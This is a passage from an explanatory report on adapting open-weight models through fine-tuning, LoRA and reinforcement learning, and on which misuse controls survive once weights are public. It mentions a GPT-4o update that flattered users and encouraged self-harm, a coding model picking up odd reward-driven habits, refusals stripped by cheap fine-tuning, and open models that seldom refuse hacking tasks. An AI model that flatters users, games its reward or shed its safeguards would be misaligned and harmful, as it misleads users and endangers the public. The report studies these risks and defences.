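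Distillation probably shortens the lag by some months for companies that can already train large models. It does much less for anyone who lacks a strong base model and the computing power for reinforcement learning. The October defences offer a partial test. If the harvested reasoning mattered a great deal, open models that began training after the defences took effect should fall further behind. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out too early to test this, only three weeks after Anthropic's announcement, and Moonshot could have collected any data it used well before then.

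## How tuning for one domain saves data and compute

A hospital, bank or software company can skip the most expensive stage of training by downloading an open-weight model and training it further for its own field. The further training usually costs a small fraction of what the base model cost. The resulting domain-specific model beats much larger general models on some narrow tasks, but on others the extra training doesn't help or makes the model worse.

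### Ways to train a base model further

Continued pretraining repeats a model's original training procedure, predicting the next token, on raw text from one domain, such as medical journals or source code. If a developer trains a 7-billion-parameter model on 10 billion tokens of such text, the rule for training compute gives 6 × (7 × 10^9) × 10^10, or 4.2 × 10^20, FLOP. Training the same model from scratch on 2 trillion tokens takes 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP, 200 times as much, because it uses 200 times as much text. At 40% of its top speed, an Nvidia A100 chip would need about 39 days for the continued pretraining and about 21 years to train the model from scratch.

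Fine-tuning needs much less text, but someone has to prepare examples that pair a request with a good answer. A bank might use customer messages that its staff have already sorted by topic. A stronger model can also generate the answers, which is a form of distillation. Three passes over 10,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each take about 1.3 × 10^18 FLOP for the same model, or under three hours on the A100.

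Reinforcement learning suits work that a program can check. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes the method in detail. Cursor is an American company whose code editor includes an AI agent. Its model makes each attempt at a programming task in an isolated copy of the code, and the training program turns the attempt's score into an advantage:

advantage = the attempt's score − the group's average score.

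If four attempts score 1, 1, 0 and 0, their advantages are +0.5, +0.5, −0.5 and −0.5. Training makes attempts with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. Some developers also divide the advantages by the spread of the scores. Cursor doesn't, because when every attempt solves the task, dividing turns trivial differences in behaviour into large adjustments.

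Training a model to raise a score can give it odd habits. Cursor's model began to write long trains of thought in code comments, and at times it used none of its tools except the command line. Cursor watched for such behaviour and occasionally added new rewards to discourage it.

During Cursor's reinforcement learning run, the model's average score and its best result from many attempts both rose. Some researchers suspect that reinforcement learning only makes a model choose more reliably among solutions it could already find. If so, the average should rise while the best result stays flat.

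### Low-rank adaptation

A developer can also save resources by training fewer numbers. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves the base model's weights as they are and learns a small correction to each large matrix of weights. A matrix *W* with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds 16.8 million weights. LoRA replaces it with

*W* + *B* × *A*,

where *B* has 4,096 rows and 8 columns, and *A* has 8 rows and 4,096 columns. Their product has the same shape as *W*, but it depends on only 2 × 8 × 4,096 = 65,536 trained numbers, 256 times fewer. The 8 is the rank. A low rank allows only simple corrections, so the method relies on adaptation to one field needing no more than that.

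LoRA mainly saves memory. For every weight it trains, the usual method stores the weight itself, a more precise copy, the latest adjustment and two running averages of past adjustments. Together these take about 16 bytes per weight, or 112 gigabytes for a model with 7 billion weights. With LoRA, the fixed weights take 2 bytes each, or 14 gigabytes in all. The corrections and the extra values stored to train them add about half a gigabyte if every matrix shrinks by the same factor. That leaves room on a 32-gigabyte gaming card for the text being processed during training.

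The saving in compute is much smaller, about a third of the total. Working backwards through the model takes 4 of the 6 FLOP per weight and token, and half of that goes into calculating the adjustments to the weights. LoRA avoids nearly all of this half. Each finished set of corrections takes up only about 55 megabytes, so a company can keep dozens of them for different jobs alongside one copy of the base model.

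Training so few numbers seems to reduce quality only slightly, at least on narrow tasks. *Security Document Classification with a Fine-Tuned Local Large Language Model* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Huang in which LoRA performed almost as well as full fine-tuning in cybersecurity. Cursor had a far larger budget and trained all its model's weights.

### How much domain data a base model replaces

Many fields have too little text to train a large model from scratch. Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, measured how far pretraining on other text makes up for this. Working at OpenAI, they trained models of many sizes to predict Python code. Some started from scratch, some had already learned from English text, and some from an equal mix of text and code in other programming languages. For each pretrained model, the team estimated how much extra Python a model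 of the same size would have needed, starting from scratch, to reach the same loss. They call this amount the effective data transferred, *D*_T, and found that

*D*_T = *k* × *D*_F^α × *N*^β,

where *D*_F is the amount of Python used for fine-tuning and *N* is the number of parameters, leaving out those that encode the vocabulary and word positions. The law counts data in characters, and the constants depend on the pretraining text:

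| Pretraining text | *k* | α | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 19,000 | 0.18 | 0.38 |
| Half text, half code in other languages | 210,000 | 0.096 | 0.38 |

Making the model ten times larger raises the amount transferred from pretraining 2.4-fold (β = 0.38), while ten times more Python raises it only 1.5-fold (α = 0.18). A tenfold larger model therefore has roughly the same effect as a hundred times more fine-tuning data. Hernandez and colleagues interpret a smaller α as meaning that the pretraining text is closer to the target. The larger *k* for the mixed text shows how much other programming languages help when Python is scarce.

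For a model with a billion parameters, close to the largest they tested, the law gives these amounts:

| Python for fine-tuning (characters) | Transferred from English | Multiple of the Python used | Transferred from text and code | Multiple of the Python used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 400 million | 4,000 | 1.7 billion | 17,000 |
| 10 million | 910 million | 91 | 2.6 billion | 260 |
| 1 billion | 2.1 billion | 2.1 | 4.0 billion | 4.0 |

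Fine-tuning a model pretrained only on English with 10 million characters of Python, about 20 books' worth, gives the same benefit as adding nearly a billion more characters of Python. The ratio of this added benefit to the actual Python data falls 6.6-fold each time the Python data grow tenfold. According to the law, English pretraining contributes as much as the Python itself at about 2.4 billion characters of Python. The bottom row is also less reliable, because the law fits well only below a tenth of the amount of data at which more would hardly help.

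Pretraining can even hurt performance when domain data is plentiful. Models with a million parameters and more than 100 million characters of Python did better when trained from scratch than when pretrained first. The pretrained models never caught up, even with 10 or 100 times as much Python as a model of that size can use. Hernandez and colleagues call this ossification. They did not try to fix it by changing the training settings, and it may not affect large models.

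The constants apply to one programming language, and they predict loss rather than success at a task. The form of the law is also uncertain. *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) fits a different equation to a model with 2.8 billion parameters. That equation includes a fixed "transfer gap" that only domain data, not further general pretraining, can reduce, but the paper presents this form as tentative too. The numbers above are therefore unsuitable for planning a medical model. The general pattern, in which a base model helps most when domain data are scarce, is better supported.

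### The first specialists

In *Don't Stop Pretraining*, Gururangan, Marasović and colleagues (2020) made an early case for continued pretraining. They trained RoBERTa, a model that fills in missing words, further on biomedical papers, computer science papers, news or Amazon reviews. They trained each version for one pass over 2 to 8 billion tokens, then fine-tuned it on two classification tasks from its domain.

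Continued pretraining on text from each task's domain raised RoBERTa's scores on seven of the eight tasks. The largest gain, from 63.0 to 75.4, was in classifying why one computer science paper cites another. The score for sorting news by topic did not change. RoBERTa had already trained on plenty of news, whereas scientific papers shared much less vocabulary with its original text. Continued pretraining on only the much smaller set of unlabelled text from the task itself gave better scores than training on the whole domain in five of the eight cases.

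Continued pretraining on an unrelated domain usually hurt performance, lowering RoBERTa's scores on five tasks. Its score for detecting partisan news dropped from 86.6 to 76.4 after training on computer science papers, although that test had only 65 articles.

In *BioMedLM* (2024), Bolton, Venigalla and colleagues took the more compute-intensive approach of training a specialist model from scratch. Their model, released in December 2022, has 2.7 billion parameters and was trained only on biomedical papers. The collection held only 34.6 billion tokens, so they trained on it almost nine times over, which took just over six days on 128 A100s. They also built a vocabulary for the field, in which "thrombin" is a single token instead of the three pieces GPT-2 splits it into. In trials with a much smaller model, the new vocabulary raised the score on MedQA, a set of US medical licensing questions,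 by about two points.

BioMedLM scored 50.3% on MedQA, while EleutherAI's GPT-Neo, a general model of the same size and similar design, scored 37.7%. On a set of yes-or-no biomedical questions, BioMedLM scored 95.7% and GPT-Neo 67.1%. On MedMCQA, a set of Indian medical entrance questions, BioMedLM scored 57.3%, close to the 57.6% scored by Google's Flan-PaLM, a model 200 times larger. But BioMedLM was trained on more than 180,000 similar questions, while Flan-PaLM was given only a few examples in its prompt. GPT-4, also given a few examples, scored 72.4%.

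The financial data company Bloomberg trained a 50-billion-parameter model from scratch on 569 billion tokens (Wu, İrsoy and colleagues, *BloombergGPT*, 2023). About half the tokens came from financial documents that Bloomberg had collected and half from public datasets, so that the model would do well in finance and keep its general abilities. The rule gives a training compute of 1.7 × 10^23 FLOP, about half of what GPT-3 took, and *FinGPT* (2023) puts the cost at $2.67 million. BloombergGPT clearly beat earlier general models of similar size on financial tasks.

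OpenAI released GPT-4 the same month. Li, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?*, compared it with BloombergGPT's published scores and with small systems that other researchers had trained for a single task:

| Task | BloombergGPT | GPT-4 | Trained for this task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging whether financial news and posts are positive | 75.1 | 88.1 | 87.1 |
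| Classifying commodity headlines | 82.2 | 86.0 | 95.4 |
| Finding names in loan agreements and similar documents | 60.8 | 56.7 | 82.7 |
| Answering a series of questions about financial reports | 43.4 | 76.5 | 61.2 |

GPT-4 reasoned better than BloombergGPT and won three of their four comparisons, by a wide margin where the task needed several steps of calculation. The cheap single-task systems, which were more specialized than BloombergGPT, won easily on headlines and names. The system that finds names uses an older statistical method rather than a language model. It also depended heavily on its training data, scoring only 17.2 when trained on general text instead of financial agreements.

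### Medical models against their own bases

Many groups have since trained open models such as Llama further on medical text and reported gains. In *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, Jeong, Garg and colleagues (2024) compared seven of these models with the exact models they came from, so that the medical training was the only difference. Because the prompt can affect scores, they tried up to 110 combinations of layout and worked examples for each model and used the best. They also resampled the test questions 10,000 times to see which differences could be due to chance. None of the papers that introduced the medical models had done this.

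An extended version by Jeong, Mani and colleagues (2024), *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, added three more models and questions about real clinical notes. With three worked examples in the prompt, the medical models did better or worse than their bases in these shares of cases:

| Test | Better | No clear difference | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|
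| Seven models, medical knowledge questions | 12.1% | 49.8% | 38.2% |
| Ten models, questions about clinical notes | 26.7% | 16.7% | 56.7% |

The researchers then fine-tuned each medical model and its base model on practice questions from the same tests. The medical models scored an average of 1.6% higher on knowledge questions but had no significant advantage on clinical notes.

Jeong and colleagues suggest that the base models may already have read much of the same medical text. That would fit the older results, since RoBERTa gained most in domains it had hardly seen and only about one-eighth of GPT-Neo's training mix was biomedical papers. Journal articles also differ greatly from the hurried, abbreviated notes that doctors write. The study covers only models from 2024 or earlier with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and only questions with a fixed set of answers. Within those limits, it is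 the most careful comparison of its kind, and it makes claims of improvement hard to accept without a test against the base model.

### Specialists against frontier models in 2026

The clearest recent wins for small models come from tasks with a fixed output format. One such task is relation extraction, where a model reads a passage and records which things are connected and how, such as who founded a company. *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier* (2026) reports results on seven general collections of passages using F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed and false relations.

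| Model | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters, fine-tuned | 0.844 |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters, fine-tuned | 0.828 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.693 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.662 |

The fine-tuned models in the table had two worked examples in the prompt, and the closed models had none. A version of the Llama model prompted without examples still scored 0.821 and won on all seven collections.

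*Security Document Classification* describes a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model fine-tuned to sort sensitive documents into 51 subcategories. The model beat leading closed models by 15 to 20 points on the main test and by 7.4 points on outside data from real use. Fine-tuning improved its choice of broad category by 8.7 points and its adherence to the permitted subcategories by 29.2 points. GPT-5 invented subcategory names of its own. Much of the tuned model's advantage came from training on the labelling scheme, which is very useful to a company that needs consistent files but is little evidence of deeper understanding.

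Results in medicine are still mixed. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) compares an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with UltraMedical, a version fine-tuned for medicine. UltraMedical did worse on both tests of jargon and was more overconfident about medical terms. The researchers examined the internals of both models and found that fine-tuning had put too much weight on a few components that respond to jargon. They found no sign that it had reorganised the model's knowledge.

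An organisation can also keep a general model and use retrieval, in which a program searches a collection of documents and adds relevant passages to the prompt. *MedMeta* (2026) tests models on writing the conclusions of medical reviews that combine several studies. Other models graded the results and scored Google's medical model MedGemma higher than the general Gemma when neither had source material. When both had it, neither human experts nor the grading models found a significant difference between them.

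In *Domain Fine-Tuning vs. Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medical Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2026), medical tuning significantly improved a 4-billion-parameter model's MedQA score, but retrieving passages from a textbook-style collection did not. This may be because an exam question describes a patient and asks for a diagnosis or treatment that may not appear in any single passage, whereas a review's conclusion rests on the studies it covers. Tuning seems to help a small model recall medical facts, which matters less when the model is given the right documents.

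The best recent example of a specialist model keeping up on hard problems comes from materials science. *FrontierMat* (2026) reports that tuning raised a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on materials research problems from 36.7% to 55.4%. GPT-6 Astra scored 53.7%, statistically level with the tuned model, and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 47.6%. The same team produced the benchmark and the tuned model, which makes it more likely that the training material resembled the test. Even so, the gain of almost 19 points is far larger than any that Jeong and colleagues found in medicine.

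### A coding product on an open base

Cursor had long depended on models from Anthropic and OpenAI, which also compete with it. In March 2026 it released its own model, Composer 2, priced at $0.50 per million input tokens and $2.50 per million output tokens. Composer 2 was built on Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5, but the launch post did not say so, as eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* recounts. Moonshot congratulated Cursor in a post that Willison (2026) reproduces, and said that Cursor was using the model under an authorised commercial partnership.

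Cursor first continued Kimi's pretraining on a large body of text, mostly code, and then briefly fine-tuned the model on coding tasks. It then used reinforcement learning in copies of its editor, with the same tools customers' agents use. To test whether the continued pretraining helped, Cursor trained three versions of a smaller Qwen model with different amounts of it, followed by the same reinforcement learning. Versions that had lower loss before reinforcement learning earned higher rewards by the end.

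Cursor tested the finished model on two public benchmarks and on CursorBench, which it built from its engineers' real sessions. The models' developers reported the scores in brackets.

| Model | CursorBench | Terminal-Bench | SWE-bench Multilingual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 36.0 | 47.3 (50.8) | 65.1 (73.0) |
| Composer 2 | 61.3 | 61.7 | 73.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.2 | 58.0 (65.4) | 75.8 (77.8) |
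| GPT-5.4 | 63.9 | 66.5 (75.1) | 76.8 |

Composer scores 25 points higher than Kimi on CursorBench, but less than one point higher on SWE-bench Multilingual if Moonshot's own figure is right. CursorBench favours Composer because the model trained in the same software on similar tasks. The benchmark is also closer to the work that Cursor sells. Its typical request is vague, runs to 390 characters and leads to 181 changed lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 lines in the SWE-bench tests. The scores suggest that Cursor's training greatly improved the model's work in Cursor's own editor and somewhat improved its programming in general.

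Independent rankings support the claim that the next version, Composer 2.5, is competitive. Artificial Analysis placed it third on its index of coding agents and second on cost per task, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*. The settings of Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 that ranked above it cost roughly 10 to 60 times as much. But GPT-5.5 scored 82.7% on Terminal-Bench, compared with 69.3% for Composer 2.5, according to Cursor's *Composer*.

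### When tuning pays

Tuning works best on a narrow task whose answers a program can check, or that has a fixed format a model can learn from examples. Private data also help, since the base model cannot have read them. Under those conditions, the four-month average lag of open models can overstate how far a tuned open model trails closed ones. The 3-billion-parameter Llama model above came out in 2024, and after fine-tuning it beat two closed models from 2026 at relation extraction, even with no worked examples in its prompt.

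Tuning does much less for broad reasoning, which depends mainly on the base model. It can also make the model forget abilities that the new text does not use, because further training lowers the loss only on that text. Mixing in general text, as Bloomberg did, reduces this risk. LoRA limits how far the model can change, and removing its added weights restores the original model.

A specialized model also becomes outdated. Jeong and colleagues point out that on a public medical leaderboard, the general Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters beat a 70-billion-parameter medical model built on Llama 2. If someone publishes a newer base model, the specialized model's owner can tune it on the same data.

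The 200-fold saving at the start of this section doesn't count the training of the base model, which someone else has already done. It also applies only to light tuning. According to The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026), a Cursor employee put the base model's share of Composer 2's pretraining at about a quarter. For Composer 2.5, Cursor reports that 85% of the total compute went into its own additional training, so starting from the base model, Kimi, saved it only 15%. Starting from Kimi also spared Cursor the experiments and failed runs that come before a successful base model. Such work made up much of the cost of GPT-3.

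Cursor has since found a partner with enough chips to train models without starting from an open one. In July, SpaceX's AI division released Grok 4.5, the first model it had trained with Cursor (Moon, 2026, *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help*). The two are also training a much larger model from scratch, using ten times as much total compute as Composer 2.5. On 30 November, Cursor's product became Grok Build, but it kept the agent software that had made it popular (Bonifacic, 2026, *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*). Companies without such a partner still depend on Moonshot, Alibaba and others to keep publishing base models. If those releases stopped, these companies could keep tuning the weights they had, but those weights would become a less competitive starting point with each new closed model.

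## Which controls on misuse survive once weights are public

The methods that let a company tune an open model for medicine or code also work for people who want to tune it to cause harm. The provider of a closed model can often spot such people and block their access. A developer that has published its weights mostly can't, because many safeguards against misuse only work if the developer runs the model itself.

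### What a developer gives up

| Control | Closed model | After the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | The provider can look for abuse across all its accounts | A hosting firm can watch its own customers, but nobody can watch private copies |
| Filters on inputs and outputs | Separate programs block dangerous requests and answers | Whoever runs the model can leave the filters out |
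| Account bans | The provider can cut a user off | A banned customer can run a private copy or find another host |
| Later fixes | The provider updates the model for everyone at once | The developer can publish a new version, but users decide whether to switch |
| Withdrawal | The provider can switch the model off | Existing copies keep working |

AISI considers these losses permanent. In April 2025, outsiders found that an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that OpenAI could not have done the same with its open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading over three million times a month.

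Refusals come with the weights because the developer trains them into the model, but people can undo them at low cost. Refusals can also weaken by accident when a company fine-tunes a model on harmless data, according to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). Z.ai wrote the framework with Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation.

Government testers have found that leading open models seldom refuse hacking tasks. UK AISI reported that safeguards barely interfered with its tests of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. V4 Pro occasionally refused, mainly when asked to work out how a program functions without its source code, but the refusals did not hold up the testing. In July, UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to write exploits or attack simulated networks. Moonshot had not yet published the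 weights then, so nobody outside the company could have altered the model.

These findings cover only hacking, and a model may be stricter about biology. They also don't show how much better closed models' safeguards are, because the testers switched off the outer safeguards on the US models. A developer may have good reasons to allow hacking work, since people who defend networks also need to write and test exploits.

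### Removing dangerous material from the training data

An attacker can't extract dangerous knowledge that a model never learned. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea by training 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without text on biology that could help someone make a weapon.

The filter has two stages. The first is a fast search for terms on a blocklist that a language model compiled from about 24,000 biology documents. About 92% of the pretraining documents contained too few of these terms to need further checking. A small classifier, trained partly on expert-labelled examples, then checks the rest. The strictest version skips the classifier and discards everything the search flags, which is 8.4% of the pretraining documents. The two-stage filter used less than 1% as much computing as the training.

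The team measured the result with a multiple-choice test of biology knowledge that is fairly harmless in itself but overlaps with what a weapon-maker would need. Always picking the longest answer scored 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing among four options, so the team dropped the questions that models could answer from the options alone. It also used a second format, in which the model rated each answer separately instead of comparing them. The filtered models did no better than chance in that format, and they showed no measurable loss of general knowledge.

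The filtered models also remained resistant to learning the missing material through 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of relevant biology text. Earlier defences added after training had failed within several hundred steps. Fine-tuning on unrelated text did not restore the knowledge, so a business that adapts such a model is unlikely to bring it back by accident.

This is strong evidence by the standards of the field, but 300 million tokens is only about 1/1,800 of the models' training data. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone able to run a short attack could also run a longer one. They think good training data would be harder to get than computing power. Producing the biology test, its companion tests and the related documents cost over $200,000, and truly dangerous material should be harder to assemble. But nobody has measured how much of it an attacker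 would need.

Filtering fails when the user supplies the information. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the summaries of biology papers. When the prompt included the relevant summary, filtered models answered well, as unfiltered ones did. A second defence, which disrupts the model's processing of dangerous topics, made models worse at using such summaries. No defence withstood an attack that combined supplied documents with further training. O'Brien and colleagues note that if a search can find the information, a person could read it without the model's help. That is less reassuring for a stronger model, which might combine and apply documents that a novice could not.

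Filtering training data mainly stops people who lack both expertise and the right documents. How well it works also depends on the kind of harm. Removing offensive text has not reliably stopped models from producing it. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts found in few documents, but not for general behaviour. Casper and colleagues list hacking as an open question because attack and defence draw on much the same knowledge. This gap is serious because government testers of open models have watched hacking more closely than any other ability.

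Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, report that OpenAI filtered gpt-oss's training data for hazardous biology and roughly halved the text from several biology datasets. The model still did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been cut this way. This seems to contradict *Deep Ignorance*, but the comparison mainly tests the halving, which leaves plenty of text to learn from, whereas O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove the topic altogether. Casper and colleagues conclude that results may depend on the details of the filter, which developers rarely publish.

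The filtered models were also small and could not hold a conversation. Each took about 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP to train by the rule for training compute, nearly 500 times less than Inkling. A larger model might piece together more from the text that gets through the filter.

### Confining dangerous knowledge to a removable part

Filtering also withholds knowledge from people with a good use for it, such as vaccine researchers. A developer that wants to serve both groups has to train two models. In July 2026 the company AE Studio, working with Anthropic, described a way to produce both models from one training run (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*).

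For each sensitive subject, the method, called GRAM, adds a small group of extra neurons, or module, to every layer of the model. Training on ordinary text adjusts the general weights as usual. On virology text, the model uses both the general weights and the virology module to predict the next token, but training adjusts mostly or only the module. Knowledge of virology therefore collects in the module, and deleting the module removes most of that knowledge. A developer of open models could publish the weights without the module and keep the complete model for vetted users.

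Roland and colleagues trained an 800-million-parameter model on 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million tokens on each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a specialised kind of code. Deleting the module for a subject worked nearly as well as filtering that subject out of the training data, and had little effect on general performance. The deletion was also about as hard to undo by retraining as the filtering was. A method meant to make a finished model forget a subject did much worse, because further training restored nearly all the knowledge.

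GRAM did better than filtering when the researchers removed the labels from half the training text. Their filter treated unlabelled text as harmless, so dangerous material stayed in the training data. GRAM left all the modules switched on for unlabelled text, and the relevant module still learned much of the sensitive content. This could matter in practice, because nobody can label trillions of tokens perfectly.

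GRAM aims to stop the same people as filtering, but the evidence for it is weaker. The largest model tested had 5 billion parameters. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* says that the tests measured how well the models predicted text, not whether they could help someone carry out a task. It adds that some dangerous abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge to separate. Removal worked better in larger models relative to their overall ability, but they still knew more about the deleted subject than smaller ones did. The researchers have not yet worked out how to turn a GRAM model into an assistant, and Anthropic has not used the method in Claude. *Does GRAM remain useful when models become capable of learning continually*, a discussion on LessWrong, raises the longer-term doubt that a capable enough model might work out the missing knowledge for itself.

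### Testing what an attacker could make of the model

A developer can also try to find out before release how dangerous malicious users could make its model. Testing only the finished model is not enough, since users can change it. OpenAI therefore trained harmful versions of gpt-oss before publishing the model in August 2025, and did not release them.

Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker who had skilled engineers, good training software, relevant data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but who could not build a comparable model from scratch. They removed the model's refusals and then trained it to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. They compared the results with OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had rated below "High", the level at which a model would, for example, give novices meaningful help in making a known biological threat.

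In biology, the altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four tests and did worse on the other three. It fell short of human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. On tests by SecureBio, an outside non-profit, it scored about the same as o3 and three to five points above the open model DeepSeek-R1. In hacking, the extra training made little difference. On five simulated networks, neither gpt-oss nor o3 ever succeeded without hints. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the altered model did not reach High in either field.

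OpenAI also asked how much gpt-oss would add to what anyone could already download. On most of the biology tests, another open model scored about as well as the unaltered gpt-oss. The altered version usually scored highest among the open models, but the others had not received the same extra training, so the comparison probably overstates how much gpt-oss added.

The budget and expertise OpenAI assumed make this a demanding test, but Wallace and colleagues had limited training data and used simple tools, and an attacker with better data and tools might achieve more. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) argues that developers should describe the attacker they have in mind before testing, including the attacker's skills, knowledge of the field, organisation, equipment, money and time. Otherwise nobody can tell which attackers a good result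 rules out. Zhang also cites the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe.

Testing can prevent misuse only if the developer is willing to hold back a model that fails, and OpenAI was judging its own product. The result also applies to only one model at one time. Eleven months later, Kimi K3 could occasionally complete a simulated network attack. Wallace and colleagues had themselves warned that a series of releases could add up to a serious risk even if each added little to the one before.

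A staged release, like GPT-2's, can give a developer time for such tests. In August 2026 Z.ai announced that it would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safeguards, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws (Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026)). Selected security partners got access first. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI said he knew of no Chinese lab that had previously given safety as a public reason for delaying weights (eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*).

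For two weeks, Z.ai restricted who could use GLM-5.3. It then published the weights under the MIT licence, which lets people use the model for any purpose. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, from the newsletter of the education company DeepLearning.AI, contrasts this temporary restriction with the standing rules at OpenAI and Anthropic, where organisations must register to use the models most capable of hacking. Two weeks is long enough to find some problems and warn some defenders, but Z.ai could no longer control who used the model once it had published the weights.

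### Hosting sites, licences and hardware

After release, some control passes to the companies that distribute or run the model. Sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can take down versions that someone has modified for harmful use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes this as a significant barrier for many casual users, though a determined person can find a copy elsewhere. Casper and colleagues report that people have made thousands of versions of open text models specifically to disable the models' safeguards.

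Firms that run open models for paying customers have more control. They can check who their customers are, filter requests and close accounts, much as a closed provider can. But they have to choose to do so, and a customer who dislikes one firm's rules can try another.

Researchers are also working on ways to trace a modified model to its original, or to hide a mark in a model's weights or the text it generates. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes such tools a priority because prevention alone will not be enough. Tse and colleagues say that people can defeat the current tools with some effort, but that the tools make anonymous misuse harder and help investigators afterwards.

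Licences offer less protection than they might seem to. In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. Only 21.2% came with an acceptable use policy, while 61.4% had a permissive licence such as MIT or Apache, which puts almost no conditions on users. Alibaba has a usage policy for its Qwen models, but their Hugging Face pages do not mention it.

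Even when a developer notices a breach, it may have trouble enforcing its policy. American courts have often declined to hold people to terms that a website merely links to. A permissive licence may override a separate policy because it already grants the rights the policy tries to limit. Such licences also rest on copyright, which requires a human author and so may not cover weights at all. A licence can influence a company that has lawyers and a reputation to protect, but it will hardly deter someone already planning a crime.

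The cost of hardware stops more people, at least for the largest models. Kimi K3 is far too big for a home computer, but GLM-5.3 has only 320 billion parameters, which at half a byte each take up 160 gigabytes, the full memory of five 32-gigabyte gaming cards. A small criminal group could afford that. Renting access is cheaper still. AISI estimated that one 100-million-token attempt at its simulated network attack cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro at the developers' own prices, compared with $85 for Claude Opus 4.6. But people who rent access depend on a company that can see their requests. Hardware costs therefore limit misuse mainly by pushing people towards hosting companies, and only if those companies monitor the requests.

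Tse and colleagues distinguish four kinds of user, from ordinary people with ready-made tools to organisations with resources similar to a developer's. They warn against considering each group separately, because a professional team can remove a model's safeguards once and publish the modified version, which ordinary users can then download without needing the team's skills. If the model is small enough to run at home, very little then prevents those users from misusing it.

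### Closed models fail too

Supporters of open weights can fairly object that closed models are not secure either. Anthropic acknowledges that a determined attacker may get past its refusals and filters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that attempts to get around safeguards still succeed at a high rate, despite progress. Some providers also let customers fine-tune closed models through their services, and researchers have used this to weaken safeguards.

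Weights can also be leaked or stolen. LLaMA's leaked after Meta had shared them with outside researchers. As of December 2025, the report's editors knew of no confirmed, public case of anyone stealing a model's weights, but they warn that AI data centres may not withstand the most capable attackers and that some of the weaknesses would take years to fix. A stolen model would be as hard to recall as a published one. It could also be more dangerous, because closed models are on average more capable and their developers may have relied on safeguards outside the model, which a thief could leave out.

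Open and closed models differ most in what happens after a safeguard fails. If someone finds a way around a closed model's filters, the provider can block that method, ban the account or withdraw the model. The developer of an open model can do none of this for copies already in circulation. The provider of a closed model keeps this advantage only while its weights are secure and it is looking for abuse, but it can work on both.

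Outsiders can inspect open models more thoroughly than closed ones. Researchers can study how an open model works, check the developer's safety claims, and attack the model as a criminal would. But even after researchers find a flaw, products built on the old weights keep it until their makers update them. Attackers can inspect the weights too, and may find attacks that also work on similar closed models.

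A closed developer can make up some of the difference in outside inspection by giving independent auditors full access to its weights, though outsiders then depend on its willingness. It can also publish the weights later if the model proves safe, whereas an open developer cannot take them back. Tse and colleagues therefore recommend a lower danger threshold for open models, because an ability that is acceptable behind a controlled service may be too risky to publish. The recommendation has some credibility because Z.ai helped write the framework that contains it, and the company's own releases would have to meet the stricter standard.

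## How open text generators have been misused, and used in defence

Most of the misuses OpenAI feared when it withheld GPT-2 involved deceiving people with large amounts of cheaply generated text. Some have since happened with open models. Few cases are publicly documented, and most involve operators who made mistakes or sent their requests through a service someone else controlled.

### What researchers expected

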